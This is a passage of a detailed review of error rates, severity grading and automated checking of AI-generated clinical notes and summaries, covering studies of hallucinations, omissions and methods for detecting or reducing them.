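| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true of individual errors, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a doctor who checked them only for invented statements would miss most of the major errors.

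The team sorted the hallucinations into four types: 82 fabrications, 56 negations, 33 "contextual" errors that mixed unrelated topics, and 20 statements of a cause that nobody had given. Negations made up 29% of the hallucinations, whereas reversed denials were only 3.9% of the findings in Fox and colleagues' scribe study, partly because that total includes omissions. The gap may also exist because Asgari's scheme has no type for an altered fact, such as a wrong dose, so the doctors may have counted other contradictions as negations.

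Asgari and colleagues consider negation errors the most worrying type. They mostly appeared in the plan, which tells colleagues and patients what to do next, and a reader who wasn't at the consultation can't tell which version is true. The plan also had more major hallucinations than any other section. The paper reports the plan's share as 21%, which matches 40 of all 191 hallucinations, so the plan probably contained nearly half of the 84 major ones.

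The overall rates combine different experiments, so they don't describe any one product. In one experiment, GPT-4 listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from its list. This experiment accounted for 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and 25 of those 54 were major. In another, the model revised notes that already contained errors, and in a third, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. The total reaches 450 notes only if all three experiments are included.

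The severity grades helped the team choose between prompts. In a revised prompt, the team told GPT-4 to include all important denials, state whether the patient had drug allergies and preserve quantities. GPT-4 produced eight hallucinations with this prompt, compared with nine with an earlier one, but major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. The drop in major hallucinations could easily be due to chance, but the drop in major omissions is less likely to be.

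In a study by Adams and colleagues, clinicians also judged incorrect statements critical more often than missing details (57% versus 37%). They graded a small transformer's summaries of 29 hospital stays by patients with HIV. Unlike in Asgari's study, a detail counted as missing here only if it concerned something the summary mentioned. The averages in the paper imply about 83 incorrect statements and 27 missing details, so the 20-point gap could be due to chance. The clinicians did not grade the severity of statements with no basis in the notes.

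### What an average hides

Williams and colleagues found much less potential for harm. They had GPT-4 summarize the doctor's notes on 100 emergency visits, and pairs of junior emergency doctors looked for errors. Only 33 summaries had no errors. Ten had an inaccuracy, 42 had a hallucination and 47 left out something relevant. A senior emergency physician graded each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, and the mean was 0.57.

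This mean is reassuring only if few of the errors are severe. Among 100 errors, a mean of 0.57 could come from 57 inconveniences and 43 harmless errors, or from eight potentially fatal errors, one inconvenience and 91 harmless errors ($8 \times 7 + 1 = 57$). The numbers on the scale only rank errors by severity, so there is no basis for counting one potentially fatal error as equal to seven inconveniences, as the mean does.

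In this case few errors were severe. Three had a grade of 4 or higher:

- GPT-4 wrote that the patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the diagnosis was migraine (grade 6).
- A summary left out that staff had raised a stroke alert (grade 4).
- A summary left out the measured pressure in the eye, which can reveal a glaucoma that threatens the patient's sight (grade 4).

The invented stroke is partly a result of the study's design. The hospital had blacked out parts of the notes to protect patients' privacy, and GPT-4 filled one gap with a diagnosis. It did the same in 14 other places. Doctors' real notes don't have these gaps, but recordings of consultations have inaudible words, and the scribes filled in some of those too.

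Hallucinations had the lowest mean grade, at 0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies. This seems to contradict Asgari's result, but many of the 48 hallucinations were routine advice, such as when to return to the emergency department. The order of the three types could also be chance, since there were only ten inaccuracies and a single grade of 6 makes up almost a third of all the points for hallucinations.

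Some of the lower grades are debatable. One summary left out a concern about an overdose of Tylenol (paracetamol), and another reported a negative result as positive on a bedside test that helps distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear problem. Both errors received a grade of 3 or lower. The wrong test result might lead to an unnecessary brain scan. The omission seems more serious because a paracetamol overdose can destroy the liver, and a different physician might well have graded it higher, though the emergency team had already judged the patient fit to go home.

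Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, report a larger share of serious errors. They are physical therapists at a hospital in Kyoto, where a commercial AI service drafts discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients. They compared 11 drafts with the medical records and graded the errors using Asgari's two grades. Nine drafts had at least one error. They found one omission and 19 hallucinations, and graded ten of the hallucinations as major. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the other 13 hallucinations.

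Ten out of 19 is 53%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 73%, so the share may be no higher than Asgari's 44%. Nakano and Imura also used "major" more broadly, for any error that could cause problems in rehabilitation planning, risk management or handover. They settled their disagreements between themselves, and they were judging drafts from a system they had helped to set up. There may have been few omissions because the prompt had the service collect information under nine headings and offer candidate items for the therapist to choose from.

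### Why the altered fact matters more than the type of error

In the scribe study, a false aspirin allergy and an invented first name were both fabrications that began with an inaudible answer. Of the two, only the allergy got the highest severity grade, because the patient had chest pain and aspirin given early in a heart attack lowers the risk of death over the following weeks by about a fifth.

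The harm to expect from an uncorrected error depends on three things:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{nobody notices}) \times P(\text{care changes}) \times \text{harm from the change}$$

The second factor here is the chance that the error, if unnoticed, changes care. Doctors treating a suspected heart attack are in a hurry and may not ask about allergies again. They also take a recorded allergy seriously, so they would probably withhold the aspirin. The patient could die as a result, although another anti-clotting drug would replace some of aspirin's benefit.

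Suppose the same false allergy appears in the note of someone with a sprained ankle, who goes home with paracetamol. The error doesn't change today's care, so a grader who considers only this visit could call it minor. But the allergy stays in the record, and if the patient has a heart attack ten years later, it may do the same damage. Adams's definition covers this case because it includes future treatment, while under Asgari's the grader has to decide whether to count it.

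Fox and colleagues' grades show how much severity can vary within one type of error. They graded groups of similar findings, and some groups describe the same error more than once.

| Type | What was wrong | Graded critical |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note lacks the diagnosis that the doctor stated. | 52 of 53 |
| Omission | The note lacks advice to stay off work, or a sick note. | 6 of 16 |
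| Invention | The note of a remote consultation describes an examination. | 42 of 42 |
| Invention | The note adds or changes details of symptoms, such as poor sleep. | 19 of 28 |
| Negation | The note denies swelling or redness that the patient had. | 13 of 16 |
| Wrong time | "Yesterday" becomes a calendar date. | 12 of 44 |
| Wrong time | A vague onset gets a specific year. | 2 of 21 |

The share of omissions rated critical ranges from 38% to 98%, depending on what the note left out. Error type still gives some indication of severity, since both groups of timing errors have low critical shares, probably because these dates seldom decided a treatment. The time of onset does affect treatment in a suspected stroke, because doctors normally give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours of it. A scribe that changed "when I woke up" to "at 9 a.m." could make a patient wrongly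 appear eligible for these drugs.

Adams and colleagues also noticed that severity depends on the case. They describe the difference between critical and minor errors as very subtle, and their clinicians usually justified a grade with reasons specific to the patient. A hospital therefore can't identify dangerous errors from a table of error types. Judging severity requires knowing what the patient came in with and what the next doctor is likely to do.

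### How far graders agree

Claude Opus 5 graded Fox and colleagues' 618 findings using written definitions. It rated 476 as critical, 140 as supporting and one as peripheral, and left one ungraded. Before grading, the same model had discarded candidates it considered unimportant, and the strict panel had rejected others as clinically unimportant, so the 77% critical share doesn't describe scribe errors in general.

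The wording of the scale also matters. While reviewing the candidates, Claude Opus 5 rated each one's importance as high, medium or low. It rated only 317 of the 618 findings (51%) as high. Of the 44 invented dates, it rated two as high in importance but graded 12 as critical.

Clinicians regraded three small samples without seeing the models' grades:

| Grader and sample | Items | Same grade | Clinician higher | Clinician lower |
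|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician on the team, facts from a related test of omissions | 20 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Physician on the team, scribe findings | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Independent clinician, other scribe findings | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

No disagreement was larger than one grade. Fox and colleagues conclude that the two clinicians tend to differ from the model in opposite directions on scribe findings, so they do not claim that the model is too harsh or too lenient. Although the physician had written the definitions, this physician's grades were lower than the models' on most of the disputed omissions and tended to be higher than Claude's on the scribe findings.

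The agreement on the scribe findings is also only slightly higher than someone could expect by calling every finding critical without reading any of them. The clinicians matched the model on 25 of 32 grades (78%), compared with an expected match of about 77% for that approach.

More troubling, the clinicians saw 13 candidates that the panel had rejected and graded 11 of them critical, including the meningitis rash that a scribe recorded although the patient didn't have it. A strict standard of proof evidently removes serious errors as well as trivial ones.

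Clinicians may disagree even about whether something is an error. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, in which ten clinicians decided whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, a measure on the same scale as kappa. If $p_a$ is the share of cases on which two clinicians agree and $p_e$ the share they would agree on by chance, then

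$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For yes-or-no answers, $p_e$ is at most 0.5, so an AC1 of 0.24 means that two of these clinicians agreed on at most 62% of the flags. Tossing coins would give 50% agreement.

This is hard to reconcile with the scribe study, whose two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. They never judged the same item, so their agreement with each other can't be calculated. They may also have seen clearer cases than the ten clinicians did. In a second study by Bergman and colleagues, clinicians searching without help found errors in only 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. Clinicians thus seem to miss many errors when they search alone but accept most of those pointed out to them.

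*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), a Belgian study, is the largest of these tests of agreement. In it, 31 clinicians judged the same 30 summaries of Dutch discharge letters, answering 61 questions about the layout of each summary and 33 about whether its content was correct and complete. The study did not use a severity scale. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, with a range of 0.07 to 0.56. They agreed least about the medication section, which also had the most hallucinations.

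Deschepper also reports an overall reliability of 0.945, which sounds like a different result but probably isn't. Averaging many graders cancels out their individual quirks. If one grader has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ graders has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.36$ and $k = 31$, this gives 0.95. So the high figure most likely describes the average of all 31 clinicians, and the low one describes a single clinician. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take about seven clinicians. Harm was graded by one physician in the emergency study and by two therapists in Kyoto. Their grades may be even less reliable than the formula implies for one or two raters, because severity is harder to judge than whether a dose matches the letter.

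### Errors in clinicians' own notes

Clinicians make mistakes in their notes too, so a serious error in a machine's note doesn't by itself show that the machine made care less safe. Asgari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moramarco and colleagues in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions, compared with 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions for notes from an early transformer.

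Asgari and colleagues report that their best prompts did better than these human writers. With one of the prompts, GPT-4 made one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes. But they compared only its major errors with human averages that apparently include minor ones. Counting minor errors too, the same prompt produced about 0.3 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions per note. That leaves only a small advantage in omissions, and the two studies may have counted omissions differently. The team also chose its best prompts based on their results on these same notes, which makes the results look better than they would on new consultations.

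The study's direct comparison of GPT-4 with clinicians is more informative. Several of the company's clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, and reviewers checked them the same way they checked GPT-4's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions. Most of the major errors in the study were omissions, so this doesn't establish that GPT-4's notes were safer. The clinicians also worked from transcripts of other people's consultations, and might have written better notes about patients they had seen themselves.

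Other vendors have also made such comparisons. Palm and colleagues found hallucinations more often in an AI scribe's notes than in physicians' notes. But their reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note, so a harmless addition counted as much as a dangerous one. The second study by Bergman and colleagues compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations in five countries, and all of its authors have ties to the scribe's vendor.

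In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated physicians' notes higher than a model's. Emergency doctors pass these notes to the team taking over a patient. The physicians' notes averaged 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and 4.50 for patient safety, compared with 4.52 and 4.06 for the model's. The physicians' notes got full marks for correctness in 91% of the ratings, and the model's in 65%.

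Reddy and colleagues compared eleven scribes with human note-takers, and the humans again did better. The recordings were difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, the five simulated visits included two with accented speakers, one with background noise and one where both people wore masks. The raters used a version of the PDQI-9, a common questionnaire on note quality. Fox and colleagues point out that when two people used the original version on 220 emergency notes in 2017, their scores had a correlation of only 0.07. The questionnaire covers organization and thoroughness as well as accuracy, so a note can lose marks for being poorly organized as well as for naming the wrong drug.

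## Can software find or reduce these errors?

Software can check a finished summary before a clinician signs it, or change how the model writes it. Current checkers detect most statements that the source doesn't support, but they often miss omissions. Methods for making models more faithful also focus on unsupported statements, and tests of these methods provide little evidence about negation or relation errors.

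### Three early checks

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues scored summaries with three kinds of automatic check:

- SummaC uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, to test each summary sentence against the source.
- QuestEval generates questions about the summary and the source, then checks whether the answers from the two texts match.
- FaR compares the medical entities in the texts, such as drugs and diseases.

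The team then compared the scores with doctors' ratings of 100 summaries of patients' questions. The rank correlation was 0.312 for SummaC, 0.171 for FaR and 0.067 for QuestEval. With so few summaries, only SummaC's figure is clearly above zero (95% confidence interval about 0.12 to 0.48).

Such checks did better on summaries of hospital stays, but Adams and colleagues found that this was partly because the checks relied too much on how many words a summary copied from the source. Copied text is usually faithful, but a check that relies on copying would probably accept the copied advice to rest in the summary of the gravely ill patient. Most checks agreed best with clinicians when given one summary sentence at a time and only the most relevant parts of the source.

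Checking a summary against a human-written note is also risky, because the note may contain errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion to the 2026 scribe study, reports an audit of 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Overlap scores add further error because a missing "no" barely changes them.

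### Checking a summary against the patient's record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for summaries of hospital stays. A language model splits the summary and all the notes in the patient's record into single claims. For each claim in the summary, a search program retrieves the most relevant facts from the record. An LLM then judges whether these facts support the claim, fail to support it or don't address it.

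In one example, a summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason, and VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported". This is a relation error, and a check that only matched entities would have missed it because the record mentions both the shock and the intubation.

To test the VeriFact software, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' stays. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the team settled disagreements by majority vote and further review. VeriFact agreed with the resulting labels on up to 92.7% of statements in the preprint and, according to Fox and colleagues, up to 93.2% (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%) in the later journal version.

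The clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5% of statements, and Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. This comparison favours the software because VeriFact was compared with the clinicians' majority vote, which removes many individual slips. A single clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with another single clinician.

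The overall agreement rate also depends mostly on statements that no clinician doubted. When at least one clinician chose "not supported", agreement fell to between 31% and 34%. Some of this drop is expected, because when one of three clinicians disagrees with the other two, only one pair in three (33%) agrees. But if all three had often recognized the same unsupported statements, agreement would have been well above 33%. Clinicians evidently seldom agreed unanimously that a statement lacked support, so even the correct answers for these statements are uncertain.

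According to CAP Today's news roundup *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*, the team acknowledges testing summaries from only one model and one collection of discharge summaries. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) notes that the record itself can contain noise. If an old note lists the wrong allergy, a record-based checker will accept the same mistake in a new summary. A checker for AI scribes also needs the transcript, because the record doesn't yet contain what the patient said today.

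### Choosing how much to flag

A checker that flags too few sentences will miss errors, but flagging too many gives clinicians almost as much to read as the source. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use a statistical method to set this balance. Their software works with any summarizer. It has GPT-5-mini rate each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), averages the ratings, and flags the sentence if the average is at or below a threshold.

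To set the threshold, the team had GPT-5 label the unsupported sentences in a set of $n$ example summaries. If $m$ is the number of these summaries in which at least one unsupported sentence escapes the flags, the software chooses the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le 0.15$$

With 86 examples, $m$ can be at most 12, since $13/87 \approx 0.149$. If new documents resemble the examples, the expected share of summaries with a missed unsupported sentence is at most 15%. A hospital could choose a stricter limit and accept more flags.

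To find omissions, the software highlights sentences in the source instead, choosing those that GPT-5-mini's ratings suggest are important but not covered by the summary. The table gives the results for three kinds of text, all summarized by Llama 3.3.

| | Consultations | Radiology reports | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported summary sentences | 4.4% | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| Summary sentences flagged | 13.7% | 24.4% | 13.5% |
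| Unsupported sentences caught | 87.5% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Source sentences highlighted | 29.3% | 26.4% | 62.0% |
| Omissions caught | 88.7% | 90.4% | 89.5% |

By these figures, about one in four flagged sentences in the consultations and radiology reports is actually unsupported. That may be acceptable, because a consultation summary has only about four flagged sentences. Highlighting 62% of the notes from a hospital stay is much less useful, because the clinician might as well read them all.

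The 15% limit applies to errors as GPT-5 defines them. On 46 documents that clinicians had also labelled, CARE flagged 88% of the sentences the clinicians considered hallucinated. This figure is approximate because such sentences are rare and the clinicians agreed less about them than about whole documents. CARE also doesn't distinguish between types of error, such as a reversed negation and an invented follow-up scan, so its rate for some types could be much lower than 88%.

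### Why LLM judges overlook omissions

The companion to the scribe study tested whether LLM judges can tell that a note lacks something. The team made 500 faulty versions, each with one error, of notes they had corrected against the transcripts. They removed a fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin (an antibiotic), in 298 versions and added or altered something in the other 202. An LLM judge then assessed the faulty and correct versions separately. A judge that always rates the faulty version lower scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

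Eight simple judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. This is probably because a judge can check an added statement against the transcript, whereas an omission leaves nothing in the note to check, so the judge has to determine what should be there.

Telling a judge model to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. One design flagged 40% of the notes with an omission, up from 10%, but its false alarms on complete notes rose from 9% to 32%. Letting another design reason at greater length raised its omission score from 0.57 to 0.67. A judge from the Gemini family showed the same gap between detecting added and missing content, although one version flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and few complete ones.

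Detection improved more when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This replaces one vague question about what is missing with many specific ones. Two methods used this approach. The first is a multi-step program in which one model lists the facts without seeing the note, another grades their importance, and a third checks the note for each fact. The program flags the note if a critical fact is absent. The second is a single long prompt, written by an optimization program, that has one model both list and check the facts.

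| Checker | Score, added or altered content | Score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple designs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Multi-step program | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single long prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better of these methods misses most notes with an omission. Suppose 15 of 100 notes leave out something important, which is about the rate in the scribe study. The long prompt would flag five or six of them and wrongly flag about five complete notes. The multi-step program raises fewer false alarms and identifies the missing fact, so the clinician doesn't have to search for it. But it costs about ten times as much per note and is poor at recognizing added content, so a hospital would need a separate check for that.

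Both methods nearly always failed when a fact missing from one section still appeared elsewhere in the note. The long prompt flagged four of 57 such notes, and the multi-step program flagged none. Some of these omissions may do no harm, but a doctor in a hurry might look only under "Allergies" and miss an allergy recorded elsewhere. The long prompt's cut-off also worked poorly on commercial scribes' notes. It flags any note with less than full marks, which would include 44% of the notes in which the strict panel had found no error.

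CARE catches far more omissions, perhaps because it also checks one source sentence at a time. But it highlights more than a quarter of the transcript, whereas the companion study looked for a rule that would leave most complete notes unflagged. The omissions also differ in kind. CARE's summaries had many naturally occurring omissions, while each test note in the other study lacked a single fact.

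Specific questions also help with false statements. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) studied LLM judges that grade answers to medical questions against a list of criteria. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high got practically the same grade as the safe answer, because no criterion mentioned the dose. In a separate test on the hardest errors, when the researchers removed the criteria about specific facts, the judges' score fell from 0.79 to 0.66 and ties between the correct and the false answer rose from 4% to 39%. The judges were grading answers rather than summaries, but a judge with a general instruction to rate a note's accuracy could easily have the same weakness.

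### Training on deliberate mistakes

A clinician still has to correct the errors a checker finds. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent errors with a training method called FaMeSumm, which shows a model faithful and unfaithful summaries of the same source. The faithful ones were sentences taken from the source, human summaries whose medical terms all appeared in the source, and sometimes a paraphrase. The researchers created most of the unfaithful ones by making simple edits to human summaries.

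| Unfaithful example | Error it imitates | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a medical term with a random one, or adds one | Entity error or extraneous fact | All three |
| Human summary with a medical term that isn't in the source | Extraneous fact | All three |
| Changes a number, such as "5 doses" to "6 doses" | Entity error | Questions, consultations |
| Swaps the entities in the summary | Entity relation error | Questions |
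| Changes "can" to "cannot" or the reverse | Negation error | Consultations (in Chinese) |

None of the edits imitates a modifier, low-specificity or template error, although template errors were the most common type in the team's count. For radiology reports, where stock sentences are a particular problem, the team created only the two kinds of example with foreign terms.

The negation edit is also narrow because it matches only *keyi* ("can") and *bu keyi* ("cannot"). In the pneumoconiosis example, the doctor wrote *bu neng*, which also means "cannot", so the edit would have skipped a human summary with that wording.

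The training method is called contrastive learning. The model turns each summary $y_i$ into a vector $h_i$, a list of numbers that represents the text. Training tries to make the vectors of faithful summaries similar to each other and different from those of unfaithful ones. For two faithful summaries $y_i$ and $y_j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

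Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The sum covers every other summary in the set, faithful or not. The method averages this loss over all pairs of faithful summaries. For example, suppose a faithful summary has a similarity of 0.9 to another faithful summary and 0.8 to an unfaithful one. With $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction is $e^9/(e^9+e^8) \approx 0.73$ and the faithful pair contributes 0.31 to the loss. If training lowers the similarity to the unfaithful summary to 0.5, the contribution drops to 0.02.

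One weakness is that each vector is an average over all the tokens in a summary. Adding or removing a single "not" in a long summary may barely change the average, and the loss doesn't isolate the word that made the summary false.

### Why rewarding "no" doesn't put it in the right place

The extra loss term that Zhang and colleagues used for medical terms, the tokens just before them and negation words starts from how often each of these occurs in the human summary. Let $b(w)$ be the count for word $w$, and let $z_t(w)$ be the score the model gives that word at position $t$, before it converts scores to probabilities. For a human summary of $n$ tokens, the added term is

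$$L_{MKI} = -\sum_w b(w)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t(w)$$

The model can lower this loss by giving the counted words higher scores anywhere in the summary, because the formula averages the scores over the summary's whole length.

The constructed summary "No pneumonia; small effusion." has six tokens, counting punctuation. The word "no" belongs in the first position. In the fourth position, where "small" belongs, it would deny the effusion. Raising the score of "no" by 3 lowers the loss by $3/6 = 0.5$ in either position, so the loss falls as much when the model moves towards the false denial as when it moves towards the correct one.

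Zhang and colleagues kept the usual training loss, which depends on position and penalizes a misplaced "no". The term they added therefore won't necessarily cause errors, but the model can't learn from it which finding a "no" belongs to. It also can't learn from it which dose belongs to which drug, because the term rewards "penicillin" and "500 mg" separately wherever they appear.

### What the doctors found

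Three doctors judged 100 summaries of patients' questions from each system, and three others judged 100 summaries of consultations.

| Text and model | Usual training, faithful for at least two doctors | New method, at least two doctors | Usual training, all three doctors | New method, all three doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (PEGASUS) | 71 | 76 | 54 | 66 |
| Consultations (mT5) | 82 | 89 | 77 | 83 |

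The improvement for questions could be due to chance. Even in the best case, where the new method fixed five summaries and spoiled none, a sign test would give $p = 0.06$. For consultations, the best case is seven fixed and none spoiled, which gives $p = 0.02$, but the evidence would be weaker if the method also spoiled some. With the medical-term loss alone, 84 consultation summaries were faithful, so most of the gain appeared only when the team used both parts of the method.

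No doctors rated the radiology summaries. SummaC scores rose from 0.235 to 0.277 on one set of reports and from 0.491 to 0.493 on the other, but this is weak evidence because SummaC poorly matched doctors' ratings of questions. The doctors also didn't sort the remaining errors by type, so we don't know whether swapping entities reduced relation errors, or whether inverting "can" and "cannot" reduced negation errors beyond the one published example.

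### Training on corrected drafts

More recent methods have a model learn from its own mistakes instead of artificial ones. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had small models turn the account of a hospital stay into discharge instructions for the patient. A detector looked for unsupported content in each draft, and the model revised the marked parts. The detector was either MedCAT, which matches medical concepts in the draft with those in the source, or a language model given a list of error types.

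The revised drafts also served as training material. Preference training gives the model pairs of summaries, here a revised version $y^+$ and the original draft $y^-$, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The usual loss for the method the team chose, direct preference optimization, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

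where $x$ is the source, $p_0$ the model before this training, $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ a constant. If both versions begin with the same words, the probabilities of those words cancel out. The training signal thus starts where the revision starts, which ties it more closely to the error than an average over the whole summary would.

Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced a summary counted the hallucinations from Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

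| Type | Plain prompt | Fine-tuning on clinicians' texts | Revision without a detector | Revision with MedCAT | Revision with the language-model detector | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Contradicted fact | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
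| Other | 10 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 57 | 31 | 25 | 22 | 15 |

Ordinary fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of hallucinations. The clinicians who wrote the original instructions knew things that weren't in the source text, so a model that imitates them probably learns to add details that aren't there either. Radiology models that invent telephone calls may have learned to do so the same way.

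Preference training roughly halved the total number of errors, but the eight contradicted facts remained. It reduced only unsupported additions, so the share of errors that were contradictions rose from about a quarter to more than half. Reversed negations would presumably count as contradictions, though the study has no separate category for them. The training pairs came from MedCAT, which can't flag a concept that the source also mentions. This may help explain why the contradictions remained, but it can't be the whole explanation, because revision with MedCAT left only one.

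These numbers are small, so the drop from 29 to 22 could easily be chance, and the drop to 15 is the best result from several versions of the method. Gemma 3, another small model, improved only from 15 to 13. The clinicians didn't count omissions, so the table can't show whether the trained model became more faithful by leaving things out. They rated its instructions as more relevant than the plain prompt's (3.90 out of 5 versus 3.23).

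### Revising a draft in a loop

Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, leave the model itself unchanged. Their program selects the most relevant source sentences, writes a draft, looks for unsupported sentences, rewrites those and checks again. It uses two signals to find unsupported sentences. One is a language model's judgment of whether the source explicitly supports the sentence. The other uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. For each new token, the program calculates

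$$\frac{\text{attention to the source}}{\text{attention to the source and to the summary so far}}$$

and averages the result over the sentence. A low average suggests that the model wrote the sentence from habit, which is how template errors probably arise. The signal is less suitable for relation errors. A model that gives the patient her mother's cancer may be paying close attention to the source while it combines the wrong parts, so the language model's judgment has to catch the mistake.

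Selecting whole sentences could lose negation in consultations, although Piya and Beheshti argue that it preserves negation. In conversation, the "no" is often a sentence of its own, so a program that scores each sentence separately could keep "Did you take any medication for it?" and drop the answer. The printed formula for this score also can't rank sentences, because it averages attention weights that add up to 1 for every token, so each sentence would score exactly 1. The actual program presumably calculates something else.

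The loop ends after a set number of rounds, when the average attention score stops changing, or when a check finds no newly flagged sentences. Under the last rule, the loop can stop with an error still in place if the rewriting step left a flagged sentence unchanged.

In the human test, 23 people compared a plain draft with the revised version for three clinical notes. They rated the severity of hallucinations from 1 (none) to 5 (severe):

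| Note | Draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 3.74 | 1.91 |
| Heart and lungs | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Cancer | 4.13 | 1.96 |

The improvement is large, but the test had only three pairs of summaries, all with hallucinations in the draft. Fifteen of the 23 raters had a bachelor's or master's degree as their highest qualification, so most were probably not doctors. The difference was much smaller on the larger test sets, which were scored by an LLM. The revised summaries of hospital notes averaged 1.88 for hallucination, compared with 2.11 for summaries from a small Llama model with a plain prompt. On doctor-patient conversations, the averages were 2.08 and 2.20.

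Neither test separated negation, relation or modifier errors. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that their method doesn't deal with subtle omissions.

### Do clinicians catch errors before signing?

Vendors and regulators rely on the clinician who signs a note to find the software's errors. The companion to the scribe study cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Unlike the LLM judges, the physicians were roughly as good at noticing omissions as false statements.

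In the scribe study, about 31 of 100 notes contained an error. If each had one error and clinicians again caught a third of them, about 21 notes would still be wrong after signing. Clinicians might catch more errors in notes of their own consultations because they remember what the patient said, but that memory may also lead them to read what they expect to see. In the vendor study by Bergman and colleagues, however, clinicians without help found errors in far fewer notes than an automated reviewer did.

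Careful checking also takes far longer than clinicians have at sign-off. The clinicians who labelled statements for Chung and colleagues spent 1,618 hours on about 40,000 judgments, or almost two and a half minutes each. At that pace, checking the 30 claims in the summary of the intubated patient would take more than an hour. Checking a note against a short consultation would be quicker than searching a hospital record, but clinicians will still have to choose which lines to check.

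In a preliminary study by Bedi and colleagues, which covered 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions in AI summaries without help. With highlights from the CARE software, they found 60.3% and took no longer. The omissions that clinicians found or the software highlighted made up 79.0% of the total, so clinicians seem to have overlooked or dismissed nearly a fifth of all omissions despite the highlights.
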